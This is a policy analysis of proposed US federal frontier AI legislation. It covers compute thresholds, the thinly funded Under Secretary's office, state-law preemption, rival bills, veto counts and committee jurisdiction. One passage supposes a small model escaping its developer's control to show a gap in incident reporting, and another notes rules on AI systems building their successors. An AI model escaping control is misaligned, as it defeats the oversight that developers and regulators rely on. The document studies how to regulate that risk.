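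The bill's instructions to the Under Secretary make the problem more obvious. Each threshold is supposed to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances will often be a reason to lower the compute threshold, which the next official to read the clause will find is forbidden. (The clause also refers to "subsection (l) of section 2", which doesn't exist. It presumably means the twelfth definition.)

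Raising the threshold could also make sense, because dozens or hundreds of models may exceed 10^26 FLOP within a few years, and many will be nowhere near the frontier. The office could then be responsible for harmless large models and have no power over dangerous small ones. No single threshold would fix both problems, but Congress could let the Under Secretary lower it as far as a floor written into the statute, perhaps 10^25 FLOP, with a set procedure and advance notice. Or it could copy the EU and let officials designate a model below the threshold when tests show that it's dangerous. Either option would give up some protection against scope creep, but much less than an unlimited power to change the threshold would.

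### An office in one line

Critics also object that the bill barely creates the office that would administer it. A single sentence in the list of definitions provides for the Commerce Secretary to appoint an Under Secretary, whereas the President normally nominates the department's under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The bill has no section establishing an office, authorises no budget and grants no special power to hire technical staff. It lets the Under Secretary charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of the register.

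The office's workload would be heavy from the start. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing verification organisations and criteria for modified models. The office would also need a confidential system for incident reports by then, and it would have to review every report developers sent.

Congress often provides money in a separate law, and Commerce could lend the office some of its staff, but the June draft's $100 million a year shows that the sponsors knew roughly what the job might cost. Without money, the office is unlikely to suffer from mission creep, but it is also unlikely to write three complicated sets of rules in six months. It might have to rely for most of its technical knowledge on the verification organisations, which developers choose and pay. The bill tries to limit the developers' influence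 with conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly report to Congress on the organisations' independence, but somebody in the office still has to be able to tell when an assessment is poor.

### The fight over state laws

Preemption of state law has caused more argument than any other part of the project. For three years, the June draft would have blocked any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that this clause would make it do more harm than good as written.

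He objected that courts might read the clause broadly, as the Supreme Court had read a federal meat law in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that couldn't walk before slaughter. The Court held that the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which the federal law didn't let states do. If judges read the AI clause the same way, it could override even a state law that governed chatbots after release, when companies could comply only by changing how they trained them. Bullock expected the draft to displace a Texas law against developing AI to make child abuse material, and some of the California privacy agency's rules on automated decisions. It might also have displaced laws on children's use of chatbots. Congress would have removed state protections in areas where the draft provided no replacement.

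The argument for a national standard is still a good one. Obernolte and Trahan argue in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that Congress should set clear national rules that protect the public and support innovation. Bullock adds that federal agencies are much better than states at writing complicated technical rules. His example is xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. California can't demand a better one, but a federal regulator with power to set minimum requirements could.

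In July the sponsors narrowed the clause to outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children and control over what their own governments buy. State attorneys general could also choose to receive developers' reports and sue under the federal law. The change won over several critics. Bullock called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a collection of endorsements from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

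The July text still has problems. It drops the three-year limit, so preemption would last until Congress repealed it. Preemption would also start as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have at least a year before they needed a federal safety framework. Until then, there might be no way for either the states or the federal government to require one. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing AI companies, supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready.

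The bill would also stop states from requiring developers to report safety incidents involving any AI model, but its own reporting duty covers only models above 10^26 FLOP. If a smaller model escaped its developer's control, the developer wouldn't have to tell the Under Secretary, and a state couldn't pass a law aimed at AI developers that required it to tell anyone else. Raising the federal threshold would widen this gap.

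The clause might not do what its sponsors intend. According to their summary, it is aimed at the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. But its text bars states from imposing "new" obligations, so California could argue that SB 53, an existing law, survives. A judge would start with the text of the statute and could reasonably find for either side.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to any preemption of state safeguards and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft had a section on whistleblowers, but it protected only people who reported a breach of federal law. In September, a coalition including the group asked Senate leaders for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), also asks for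 safety standards set by the government rather than the companies.

### Trahan's revisions and the other proposals

By November Trahan had moved towards the critics' position. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. The new version would displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also broaden incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits when a developer lets AI systems do most of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement).

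The change to preemption would also make the raise-only threshold less harmful, because a state could cover smaller models even if the Under Secretary couldn't. But somebody would have to decide which law is stricter. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is clearly weaker than a 72-hour one, but a state law with a lower compute threshold and a longer deadline would be stricter in one way and weaker in another. The result might then depend on whether a court compared whole laws or single clauses.

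A second House proposal, the SAFE AI Act, starts from the same position on state law. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of it on 19 November. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs describes it as a floor, not a ceiling, and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Maloy's support shows that a Republican can back federal rules without asking Congress to preempt state law in exchange. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text, where most of the difficult questions about scope will arise.

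In the Senate, Democrat Amy Klobuchar has been negotiating a different kind of law with Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a "duty of care" that would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Commerce Secretary could ask for proof and send government auditors to test products. The negotiators were also discussing limits on state laws about certain risks and a power to block unsafe models, with a role for the federal courts.

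A duty of care can adapt to new dangers without an amendment, so it would avoid the FRONTIER Act's problem with small models unless the drafters added a compute threshold. But companies would find it much harder to predict what the duty required. Reuters couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable", and officials and judges might take years to settle the meaning, as with the Financial Stability Oversight Council's undefined "threat". Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators might introduce the bill the following week. They left for the election recess without advancing a broad AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

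| Proposal | What brings a company or model into scope | Main power over dangerous models | State laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, July | 10^26 FLOP, then revenue and spending together | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model if catastrophic risk is imminent | Displaced on three subjects |
| Trahan's revisions, November | Not yet published | Not yet published | Displaced only if less strict |
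| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Frontier AI | Emergency authority for serious and immediate danger | States can go further |
| Klobuchar, Thune and Cruz talks, September | Not settled | Government auditors, and possibly a power to block models, with court involvement | Displaced for certain risks |

Senator Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, published a broader framework in October. NIST would write safety standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would check that developers met them before release. But the framework also calls for human oversight of AI in hiring, health care and credit, and a way for people to challenge decisions. If Congress gave all of this work to one agency, the agency would have the problem Biber describes, in which handling complaints that can be counted takes attention away from preventing disasters that haven't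 happened.

Developers have also made proposals. In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the President's voluntary testing order by calling for mandatory third-party testing (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In November he set out a fuller plan, which included a government power to block risky training and a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The waiting period would regulate a developer's internal use of a model for its own research, which most bills cover only through reports.

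David Sacks, the White House adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry uses regulation to serve itself. The worry is fair when a market leader asks for rules, since a big company can absorb legal costs that would sink a small one. But under tiers like the FRONTIER Act's, the most expensive duties would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals, and a waiting period would mainly slow down whoever was ahead. The charge would fit much better if every developer needed a licence or if the leading companies wrote their own standards.

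### Committees with their own remits

Democrats won both chambers in November, so they will control the committees from January. Bills that the current Congress hasn't passed will expire, and the sponsors will have to introduce them again. President Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign new rules, because he thinks existing law is adequate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Going by the count that Lau and colleagues give, Democrats have at least 259 and 56. They would need up to

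290 − 259 = 31

House Republicans and

67 − 56 = 11

The bill would need votes from Republican senators even if no Democrat voted against it. This gives Democrats a reason to keep Republicans such as Obernolte and Maloy involved, although in return for his support Obernolte has so far wanted broader preemption than many Democrats will accept.

Congress also has to decide who should write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea in November to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI, which would include members of both chambers. He lost the contest for Democratic leader on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said whether he supports the idea.

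The case for a special committee is much like the case for a single AI regulator. A special committee could consider the whole subject, while under the current system as many as eight committees would again share a bill like the June draft. But the existing committees know their agencies and already have staff. Select committees also often lack the power to send a bill to the floor, so a new panel could hold hearings on every part of AI policy and still depend on Energy and Commerce to advance legislation.
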